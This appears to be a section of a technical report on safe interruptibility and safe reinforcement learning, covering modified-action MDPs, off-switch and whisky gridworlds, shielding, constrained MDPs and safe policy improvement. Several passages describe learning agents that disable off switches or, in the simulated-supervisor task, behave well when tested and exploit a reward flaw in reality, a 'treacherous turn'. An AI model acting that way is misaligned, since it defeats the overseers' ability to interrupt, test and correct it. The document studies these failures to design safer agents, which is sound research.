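Langlois and Everitt extend the MDP with a function P_A(a|π,s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. They call the result a modified-action MDP. The agent's policy π is the virtual policy, and the policy it carries out after any override is the empirical policy.

Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are the special case in which P_A(a|π,s) equals INT_θ(π)(a|s). Other choices of P_A can describe a list of forbidden actions, a damaged motor, or the errors from compressing a policy to fit a small computer. P_A may also depend on the whole policy, not just on what the policy would do in s. For example, a supervisor might run the policy in a simulation, or examine the activity inside a neural network, before letting the agent act.

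### Three objectives that come apart

An algorithm for ordinary MDPs may search for the policy with the highest return, for values that solve the Bellman optimality equation, or for a policy that is greedy with respect to its own action values. All three searches end at an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP, but they can end at different policies when there are overrides.

Evolution strategies and other black-box search methods optimise return directly, by testing whole policies and moving towards those with the highest returns. Since an override affects the returns, these methods search for the policy that does best given the override, which may be one that escapes it.

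Q-learning is designed to solve the Bellman optimality equation, which does not contain P_A. R and P describe what follows from an executed action, regardless of who chose it. The maximum is taken over all the entries for the next state, even if the override would prevent the agent from taking the best action there. The solution is therefore Q* for the task without overrides. Langlois and Everitt considered this one of their more significant results. It extends Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning to overrides that depend on the whole policy, again provided that exploration remains infinite under the override.

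SARSA is designed to find a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values, but an override makes it unclear which policy is the agent's own. Virtual SARSA draws the next action in its target from the virtual policy. When the overrides are interruptions, it is the same rule as Safe-Sarsa, and it too converges to Q* under a GLIE-like condition. Empirical SARSA is ordinary SARSA. Its target uses the action the agent executes, so it accounts for the override.

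Even so, empirical SARSA does not maximize reward. Its policy picks the action with the highest entry in the current state, as if the agent were certain to execute it. The policy therefore accounts for the override at every later step but not at the current one.

Langlois and Everitt describe the difference using two incentives. An agent has an adversarial state incentive if it gains by moving to states where the override constrains it less, for instance by disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it gains by adjusting its present choice, or the structure of its policy, to avoid the override. Reward maximization creates both incentives, empirical SARSA creates only the state incentive, and Q-learning and virtual SARSA create neither.

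Empirical SARSA may also have no fixed point to converge to. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state and γ = 0.9. Actions 1 and 2 end the round with rewards of 2 and −2, respectively, while action 3 gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. The override replaces action 3 with action 2 only when the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1.

No policy here is greedy with respect to the values it produces. If the policy always takes action 1, the entry for action 3 is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. This is more than the 2 for action 1, so a greedy agent should switch to action 3. But if the policy always takes action 3, the next executed action is always action 2, and the entry for action 3 falls to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, which makes action 1 better again. A policy that mixes the two isn't greedy either, because action 3 is worth more than 2 under every mixture.

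### A supervisor who tests the policy first

Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions in a task with a supervisor. The agent first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and it gets its choice 90% of the time. In either place it can complete the job or exploit a flaw in the reward function. The reward for completing the job is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent arrives in reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, which gives a reward of −3.

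They trained each of four algorithms 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of the same algorithm ended with the same policy. The average returns below follow from the rewards and the 90% rule.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
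| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the job would average 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA learned worse behavior than this, although according to Langlois and Everitt they started out choosing reality and completing the job there, because of how they broke ties between equal entries.

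Only exploration lets the Q-learning agent discover that exploiting the flaw in reality yields 3. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the simulated agent does something other than exploit the flaw 6.7% of the time, and the real agent then acts freely. These free actions are enough to set the entry for exploiting to 3. The forced aborts update only the entry for aborting.

In empirical SARSA, the forced aborts lower the value of going to reality, so the agent chooses simulation. It continues to exploit the flaw in both places because the update rule does not connect what the agent does in simulation with what the supervisor does in reality. The evolution strategy can find this connection because it compares whole policies, though it needed far more experience than the other algorithms. The agent it trains behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

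Langlois and Everitt called this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until it has more to gain by not cooperating. They considered Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably preferable despite earning the least, because the supervisor can see them trying to exploit the flaw. The supervisor learns that the reward function is wrong, but gets no useful work from the agent in the meantime.

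### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already tested neural networks with interruptions. The test takes place in a small warehouse, where the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 at every step. Its route passes through a cell where, with probability 50%, an interruption holds it until the episode ends at step 100. A button away from the route disables the interruptions.

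*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same test, gives an uninterrupted agent's return as 42 for the direct 8-step route and 38 for the 12-step detour over the button. An interrupted agent gets −100, so the direct route averages −29, and an agent that only maximizes reward should press the button. Leike and colleagues scored safety using only the uninterrupted episodes, in which the direct route is better by 4.

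They trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each, with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts the policy directly with the help of learned state values, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of the deep Q-network that keeps Q-learning's target, did not. These results agree with Orseau and Armstrong's theory, although their theorems cover neither network.

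The result for Rainbow depended on which action the agent recorded during an interruption. The environment replaced the agent's intended move, left, with up, which kept it in the same cell. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow updated the value of up instead of left. Otherwise the value of left would have averaged episodes in which the agent got through with episodes in which it got stuck, and pressing the button would have looked worthwhile to the agent.

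In another of their tests, an agent does worse by ignoring changes to its own policy. On its way to a gold coin worth 50, the agent can drink a flask of whisky worth 5. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the coin. Rainbow drank the whisky, because Q-learning's target values the next state as if the agent could still walk straight to the coin. With SARSA's target, Rainbow learned to avoid the flask. Leike and colleagues had turned off Rainbow's usual multi-step targets, because with three-step targets even the Q-learning version quickly learned to avoid the flask.

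Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with slightly modified grids, using lookup tables for Q-learning and SARSA. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

With a standard step size of one over the visit count, the agents learned extremely slowly how bad a permanent interruption is, so Langlois and Everitt used a constant step size of 0.1 on the off-switch grid. Some virtual SARSA runs then switched back and forth between strategies, and Langlois and Everitt attributed this to the constant step size. The amount of training is unclear, because the captions in the main text give 15 runs and 100 million steps, while the appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps. The instructions for their published code, *MAMDP Experiments*, also specify 10 runs.

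A designer can make Q-learning ignore the off switch but avoid the whisky by having the agent record the action it executed in the first case and the action it chose in the second. Recording the chosen action makes the random moves after drinking part of how the environment responds, so Q-learning takes them into account. Langlois and Everitt note that this second method requires the override to depend only on the current state and what the policy does there. It would not work for the supervisor who tests the policy in simulation.

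### Why "on-policy" is a poor predictor

Leike and colleagues attributed the contrast between Q-learning and SARSA to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt disagreed because virtual SARSA is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since virtual SARSA learns about the policy the agent chooses rather than the one it executes. Empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy are better evidence against Leike and colleagues' explanation. Both learn from the executed behavior, so they are on-policy under either definition, but in the supervised task one avoids the supervisor and the other deceives it.

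In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, even a method designed to raise the return failed to do so under an override. An agent repeatedly chooses among three levers that pay 1, 0 and −1. The override tends to pull whichever levers the policy makes least likely, so the agent does best by mostly choosing the worst lever. The evolution strategy did this and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always chose the best lever and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, makes actions more likely in proportion to the returns that follow them. It split its choices almost equally between the levers that pay 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54, the lowest result. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behavior to future work.

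### Interrupted CartPole

In the 2017 notebook *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Richard Möhn tested interruptions in CartPole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In the interrupted version, the episode ended whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right of the center. He compared Q-learning with SARSA(λ), a multi-step form of SARSA. Both used linear function approximation and explored with ε = 0.1. For each combination of algorithm and task, he ran 156 training rounds, each starting from scratch and lasting 200 episodes of up to 500 steps.

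Möhn first reported that SARSA(λ) spent 4 to 6 times as many steps on the left when interrupted as when uninterrupted, and Q-learning 2 to 3 times as many. He later marked the notebook "Outdated" and wrote that these conclusions appeared not to hold up. The results varied too much from run to run. In one comparison, the interrupted Q-learning agent spent three times as many steps on the left as on the right, while the uninterrupted agent divided its time about equally. In another, interruptions moved both algorithms' carts to the right, towards the place where the interruptions happened.

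He corrected several flaws in a second notebook and used ten times as much data. It gives these average positions, where negative numbers are left of the center:

| Algorithm | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Shift to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 | 0.060 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | 0.087 |

Q-learning, the algorithm that interruptions should not affect, shifted slightly more. But the standard deviation of the position was between 0.37 and 0.49, and the notebook contains no estimate of how much the averages would vary if the experiment were repeated. Möhn wrote that he ended up with "more questions than answers".

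Even a clear shift to the left would not contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem. Möhn's interruptions ended the episode instead of making the agent follow another policy, so they changed the task, as carrying the warehouse robot indoors did. A Q-learning agent with correct value estimates then has good reason to stay away from the line. The interruptions also took effect every time, so the agents could not learn what lay beyond the line. Möhn proposed a follow-up with Orseau and Armstrong's form of interruption and their schedules for θ and ε.

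His agents also used linear features instead of a table. This matters even when the interruptions take the right form and the values converge.

### When two states share a value

Tabular Q-learning tolerates interruptions because the frequency of visits does not affect its limit. With shared parameters, this frequency can make the values diverge or change the limit they converge to. The following example is new to this report.

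An agent starts each round at a fork, with one road to state x and one to state y. In either state it takes action L or R, receives a reward, and the round ends. The reward for L is 1 in x and 0 in y, and the reward for R is 0 in x and 0.8 in y. The agent keeps one value for L and one for R, which both states share. With γ = 0, each value is an average of immediate rewards. Neither road gives a reward, so the agent picks between them at random.

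Without interruptions, x and y each get half the visits. The value of L converges to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the value of R to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the agent prefers L.

Now suppose an operator requests an interruption at the fork in every round, and an interruption makes the agent take the road to y. With θ = 0.4, the agent chooses its own road in 60% of rounds and so reaches x in only 30%. The value of L falls to 0.3, the value of R rises to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the agent prefers R.

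| θ | Share of visits to x | Value of L | Value of R | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 | L |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.44 | L |
| 0.4 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.56 | R |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.76 | R |

The preference changes when θ exceeds one-ninth. R is the better choice while the interruptions last, but if they stop, an agent that still prefers R earns 0.4 per round instead of 0.5 until it relearns.

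The update rule here is neutral because whenever the agent takes L in x, the shared value moves towards 1, whatever θ is. If exploration and θ follow a suitable schedule, the agent meets both conditions of dynamic safe interruptibility. Yet interruptions have changed its policy, and as θ approaches 1, the value of L approaches 0.

The average update shows why. Let d(x) and d(y) be the fractions of visits to each state, and let v be the shared value of L. The average correction to v is proportional to

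d(x) (1 − v) + d(y) (0 − v)

which is zero when v = d(x)/(d(x) + d(y)). With a shared v, the two corrections have to balance, and the visit frequencies determine where they do. A neutral rule therefore preserves the fixed points of a table, but not necessarily those of shared parameters.

Switching to SARSA or Safe-Sarsa would make no difference, because with γ = 0 the next action has no effect on the target. Discarding the interrupted step at the fork would not help either, because the agent would still learn from the step in y that follows. Discarding the whole interrupted round would restore the original values here, but this method can itself create a bias, as in the earlier example with interrupted episodes.

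Another remedy is to weight the updates. If the agent multiplies its step size by 0.5/0.3 in x and 0.5/0.7 in y, both states count equally again, and the values return to 0.5 and 0.4. But these weights depend on θ, so the update rule is no longer neutral. In this example, the agent can remove the influence of interruptions on its policy only by giving up neutrality, which was supposed to prevent that influence.

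The effect disappears if the agent can represent x and y separately, and a large enough neural network may do this well. On the off-switch grid, an agent that always takes the direct route spends more than 85% of its steps under interruption, because an interrupted episode lasts 100 steps and an uninterrupted one only 8. Rainbow still ignored the button, probably because a network with two layers of 100 units can easily distinguish the cells of such a small grid. In a large task, a network has to treat many states alike, so it is not guaranteed to distinguish the ones that matter here.

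### Language-model agents

Many current language-model agents learn through policy-gradient methods rather than Q-learning or SARSA. One such method, GRPO, samples several attempts at the same task and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO learns no action values, so the tabular theorems do not apply, and its update lacks the maximum over next actions that keeps overrides out of Q-learning's update. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four somewhat older models on a text version of the off-switch grid without training them on it. The models' average safety scores were −45.9, −17.8, 30.4 and 41.3. The low scores do not show that a model avoided interruption, because the prompts did not explain the goal or the rewards, and a model that wandered for all 50 steps would get −50. The highest score does not show safe behavior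 either, because that model mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect, walked into it and, when interrupted, concluded that it had picked up the item. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with GRPO, but on other gridworlds, so their experiments do not show how GRPO training changes a model's response to interruption.

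## Safety requirements that hold while the agent is learning

Neither definition of interruptibility limits the harm an agent can do when nobody interrupts it. Dynamic safe interruptibility even requires infinite exploration, so an agent that satisfies it has to keep trying every harmful action it can take. This is tolerable only if the agent can recover from anything it does.

### When a mistake is permanent

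Suppose that in some state, one of two actions permanently disables the agent. The agent already ranks this action last and explores with the GLIE schedule ε = 0.5/n(s). The chance that it has never taken the action after a million visits is about 2.6%, the same as for the untried button on the two-button machine, and this chance approaches zero as visits continue. The schedule ε = 0.5/n(s)² decays too fast to guarantee infinite exploration. It gives the agent a 64% chance of surviving forever, but on the two-button machine it gives the same chance of never finding the rewarding button. If the agent doesn't know which situation it is in, it has no schedule that suits both.

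The SARSA theorem excludes actions the agent cannot recover from by assuming that it can get from any state to any other, a property often called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems lack this property and would break before they had explored much. A wrecked agent also stops updating its other Q-values, so any errors in them remain. The Q-learning theorem allows data from separate trials, but in practice that means replacing each wrecked robot.

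Moldovan and Abbeel restricted exploration to policies that let the agent recover from any state it visits. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an agent that starts from states and actions known to be safe and explores outwards, assuming that neighbouring states are about equally dangerous. Either agent may miss the best policy if that policy passes through a state the agent cannot show to be safe.

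### Optimal in every computable environment

Cleverer exploration does not remove the conflict. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) considered every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy. These environments never restart, and what happens next may depend on the whole history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled so that maximal reward forever is worth 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in all of these environments, the gap between its value and the best policy's value shrinks to zero over time with probability 1. As in Orseau and Armstrong's definition, the comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up.

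The theorem needs one assumption about the agent's actual environment, which is that no course of action makes the value approach 1. Cohen and colleagues call this No Heaven. Under this assumption, for any event E, with probability 1, E either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event E is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and following some computable policy for k steps from that situation would bring about E with probability at least ε, where k and ε > 0 are fixed. Otherwise, E has become inaccessible.

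Let E be the agent's destruction. Then the agent is either destroyed or eventually has no more recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second case incapacitated. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing most of its other abilities too.

The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything. Suppose the agent carries out some k-step plan only n times, although the situation where the plan starts keeps recurring. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the agent carries out the plan once more, and then give maximal reward forever. Because the agent never carries it out again, its history is the same in both environments. In the second, completing the plan again has value 1, while the value of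 the agent's policy stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. This gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there.

An asymptotically optimal agent therefore carries out the plan infinitely often. If the plan destroys it with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.001, this bound falls below 1% after about 4,600 attempts.

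A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but "keeps recurring" then means that the situation takes up a positive fraction of all time steps.

Much of the argument depends on the word "incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself, and that destruction might become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that leave the agent's abilities intact. The theorem also covers welcome events, which likewise either happen or become inaccessible. The theorem does not apply to Q-learning, which is not guaranteed to be optimal outside finite MDPs. It would apply to an agent that was safely interruptible in every computable environment, because Orseau and Armstrong's definition requires asymptotic optimality even when nobody interrupts.

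### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues concluded that designers should aim for something weaker than asymptotic optimality. They consider it reasonable that a Bayesian agent, which weighs what it might learn against what it might lose, can decide at some point that exploring is no longer worth the risk.

They also proposed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's next steps, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it can learn only a finite amount, so the probability of handing over control tends to zero. In the limit, Mentee's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.

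Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of their agent, Mentee, on 10-by-10 grids where about a fifth of the cells were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act on 6.7% of steps.

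Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs, because only its exploration is supervised. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that some risk of this kind is unavoidable in general, since an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does.

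The probability of success in this setting is the product of the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the agent's total shortfall against the mentor over the whole run to go to zero as runs get longer, which is much stricter than requiring the average error to shrink.

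### Shielding

If a designer knows in advance which actions are dangerous, a separate program can block them, whatever the agent has learned. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues called such a program a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The safety specification defines which sequences of observations and actions are permitted. It is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows". Any forbidden sequence must be recognisable after finitely many steps. The agent and its environment must produce only permitted sequences, both during and after learning.

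The designer also supplies a coarse model of the environment, which must allow everything the real environment can do. Before learning starts, a program treats the model and the specification as a game. The environment chooses the next observation, the controller chooses an action, and the controller loses if the sequence becomes forbidden. Let W be the set of positions from which the controller can avoid losing forever. In position g, after observation l, the shield permits the actions

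{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ gives the next position.

One example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100. Computing the shield meant solving a game with 602 positions, which took less than a second.

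The shield and the environment together form a new MDP, so Q-learning and SARSA converge under their usual conditions, except that the requirement to try every action infinitely often applies only to permitted actions. The agent has to observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment's, unless the environment's state already determines which actions the shield permits. If the shield replaces forbidden actions instead of removing them, it must always choose replacements by the same rule. In that case the agent may also keep choosing forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

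In the water-tank experiments, Q-learning and SARSA reached an optimal policy with or without the shield, but sooner with it. Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network to drive a simulated car around a block. The car never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. The shield did not depend on a convergence theorem, and none covers that network.

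A shield fails if its model leaves out something the environment can do. If the valve sometimes let in 2.5 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 100.5. After any observation that contradicts the model, the shield permits every action from then on, because Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts such an observation as a win for the controller.

Recent work tries to learn the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each unknown transition probability with a range that contains it with high confidence. Its shield keeps the probability of a violation at or below a chosen limit p for every combination of probabilities within these ranges. It does this by tracking how much of p remains and allowing only choices whose worst-case expected use of p is within the remaining amount.

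Confidence intervals on transition probabilities narrow slowly. If an agent takes an action 100 times without an accident, an exact two-sided 95% interval still allows an accident probability of up to 3.6%. No number of safe tries can prove that an accident is impossible, so the designer has to know which transitions can occur or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

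Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Their shields met the required safety level in all of them, while shields built from single best estimates often fell short when samples were few. With too little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. They used three training runs and 15 evaluation episodes for each setting, too few to measure small violation probabilities precisely.

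The samples came from a simulator, where the learner could try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The learner still has to explore unsafely, but not in the real world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) instead describes a shield that learns during operation. It requires a backup controller, a region in which that controller is known to keep the system safe, and smooth dynamics. *RECREG* (2026) offers a model-free mode in which the agent learns to estimate how dangerous each action is. The guarantee is again that the estimates converge, so blocking is only as reliable as the current estimates.

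### Limits on total violation

In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent should maximise reward while keeping its expected cost per episode at or below a limit, τ. Write V_c(π) for the expected cost of policy π in one episode. If the agent uses policies π₁, …, π_K over K episodes, its total violation is

max(0, V_c(π₁) − τ) + … + max(0, V_c(π_K) − τ)

The agent's regret is the total expected reward it loses compared with using the best policy within the limit from the start. A safety requirement for the learning period is a bound on total violation that holds with high probability for every K. Without the maximum in the formula for total violation, an agent could exceed the limit by 1 in every other episode, stay under it by 1 in the others, and have a total violation of zero.

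The 2021 paper *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* shows how an agent can avoid violations altogether if it starts with a policy known to be safe. The agent evaluates every policy with deliberately pessimistic estimates of costs and transitions. At first even the starting policy looks unsafe on these estimates, but the agent runs it anyway. As data accumulate, the estimates become less pessimistic and other policies close to the starting one count as safe, so the agent can begin to look for more reward.

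Without a safe starting policy, some violation during learning is hard to avoid, so what matters is how fast it grows with the number of episodes, K. According to *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), Efroni and colleagues proved in 2020 that both violation and regret can grow as slowly as √K. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives a bound of K^0.93 on both for a different algorithm. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), the agent aims below the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as K^(-1/6). Its total violation stays nearly constant, but its regret can grow as K^(5/6).

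The table applies these rates to a million episodes. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the comparison between rows means anything.

| Result | Total violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | 380,000 | 380,000 |
| *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* | about constant | 100,000 |

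A nearly constant violation can still be large. The proof bounds the violation in each episode only after an initial period, whose length does not depend on K, and the agent may break the safety limit throughout that period.

A bound can also apply to the policy the agent returns after learning instead of the policies it used while learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives the number of episodes needed to return a policy within ξ of the best. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this number is SAH³/ξ² if the returned policy may exceed the limit by up to ξ, and SAH⁵/(ξ²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all. Here ζ measures how far below the limit a policy can get. With H = 10 and ζ = 0.5, allowing no violation in the returned policy takes 400 times as many episodes, and the agent may still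 exceed the limit during any of them.

Constrained MDPs also limit only the expected cost. If the limit τ is 1, a policy can incur a cost of 100 in one episode out of every hundred, and none in the others, and still satisfy the constraint. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and Xue, 2026) replaces the limit on the episode's total with constraints on individual steps. The agent has to learn which actions are safe, and the paper's general bound on its violations still grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes.

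### Testing a policy before using it

An operator who already has an acceptable policy may only want assurance that a new one is no worse. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, called a learning algorithm safe if

P(the algorithm returns a policy with performance below ρ₋) ≤ δ

where performance is expected return, and the user chooses both the minimum, ρ₋, and the permitted error rate, δ. In their experiments, ρ₋ was the estimated performance of the current policy and δ was 5%.

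The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to pick one candidate policy and the rest to test it. If it chose among many policies using the test data, it would probably find one that passed by luck. To test the candidate, it multiplies each recorded return by the probability that the candidate would have made the recorded choices, divided by the probability that the old policy made them. The average of these weighted returns estimates the candidate's performance without running it. If a lower confidence limit on this average reaches the required performance ρ₋, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the operator keeps the old policy.

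The test needs so much data because a few rare episodes can have weights large enough to dominate the estimate. Suppose the old policy takes a certain action half the time, the candidate takes it 90% of the time, and an episode has ten such choices. The candidate would take the action all ten times in 35% of episodes, but the old policy does so in only one episode in 1,024, so the return from each such recorded episode has a weight of 357.

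In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strictest version of the test could certify an improvement after 900 episodes, or 400 with a more careful choice of candidate policy. Versions based on convenient but false statistical assumptions needed as few as 50. When Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm repeatedly, it wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car and never in their other two tasks, though one of those had only ten trials. These runs reused old test data to save episodes, so the formal guarantee applied only until the first change of policy.

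Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the upper bound on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing, although the true chance may be much lower. The guarantee also requires that the environment does not change between recording the episodes and using the candidate policy. A policy that occasionally does severe damage can still pass the test if its average return is high enough.

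Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, built the caution into the policy itself. Their agent copies the current policy, the baseline, for any state-action pair with too few records and optimises only the rest. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the guarantee as

P(performance of new policy ≥ performance of baseline − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

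where ζ is now a permitted loss. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the data this requires for each pair as substantial. Researchers therefore usually choose the minimum number of records by hand and work out how large a loss the guarantee then allows.

Most of these guarantees apply to lookup tables and fixed datasets. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to agents that keep learning with neural networks. It proves that performance improves steadily if each update keeps the policy close enough to the previous one. The guarantee depends on how well the agent has learned to predict transitions and rewards. On 57 Atari games, the resulting algorithm matched or exceeded strong existing methods.

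### Safe but useless agents

An agent can meet all of these requirements without accomplishing its task. A robot that never moves may satisfy a shield's specification, an agent that runs its safe starting policy forever has no violations, and an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" never returns a bad policy. A safety guarantee is therefore much more useful with a separate guarantee of performance.

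Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, allowing it could lead to a violation that nothing could later prevent. Q-learning still finds the best policy among those the shield allows. Shielding may even raise reward during learning. In cliff walking, a shield that blocked only the step off the edge would let an exploring agent take the shortest route without falling.

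Tighter limits make the guarantee weaker. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bounded how much return a policy has to give up to comply with their shield. Let e be the error in the shield's estimates of danger, and let m be the margin between the permitted violation probability and the shield's estimate of the lowest one achievable. With rewards between −1 and 1, the loss is at most

[2/(1 − γ)] × e/(e + m)

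For γ = 0.9 and e = 0.001, this is 0.2 when m is 0.1 and 1.8 when m is 0.01. Having to learn the model adds a further loss, which shrinks with more data.

A policy that has to beat a baseline starts out as competent as the baseline, but it is not guaranteed to improve. In Mountain Car, however, every version of Thomas and colleagues' test found an optimal policy once it had 5,000 episodes. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) compares such tests on synthetic data in more than 2,000 repetitions. With 500 samples or fewer, choosing the policy with the best estimate worked better than the cautious methods. With 1,000 or more, the paper's own cautious method gave the largest gains while keeping its error rate at or below 5%.

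In constrained MDPs, some of the loss is provably unavoidable. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) shows this with two tasks, each with one state and one constraint, that an agent cannot tell apart quickly enough. If the agent's violation in one task grows more slowly than √K, where K is the number of episodes, its regret in the other is at least of order √K/ρ with a probability of nearly three-quarters. Here ρ is the margin by which a strictly safe policy stays below the constraint's limit. Over a million episodes, this lower bound is on the order of 10,000 for ρ = 0.1 and 100,000 for ρ = 0.01.
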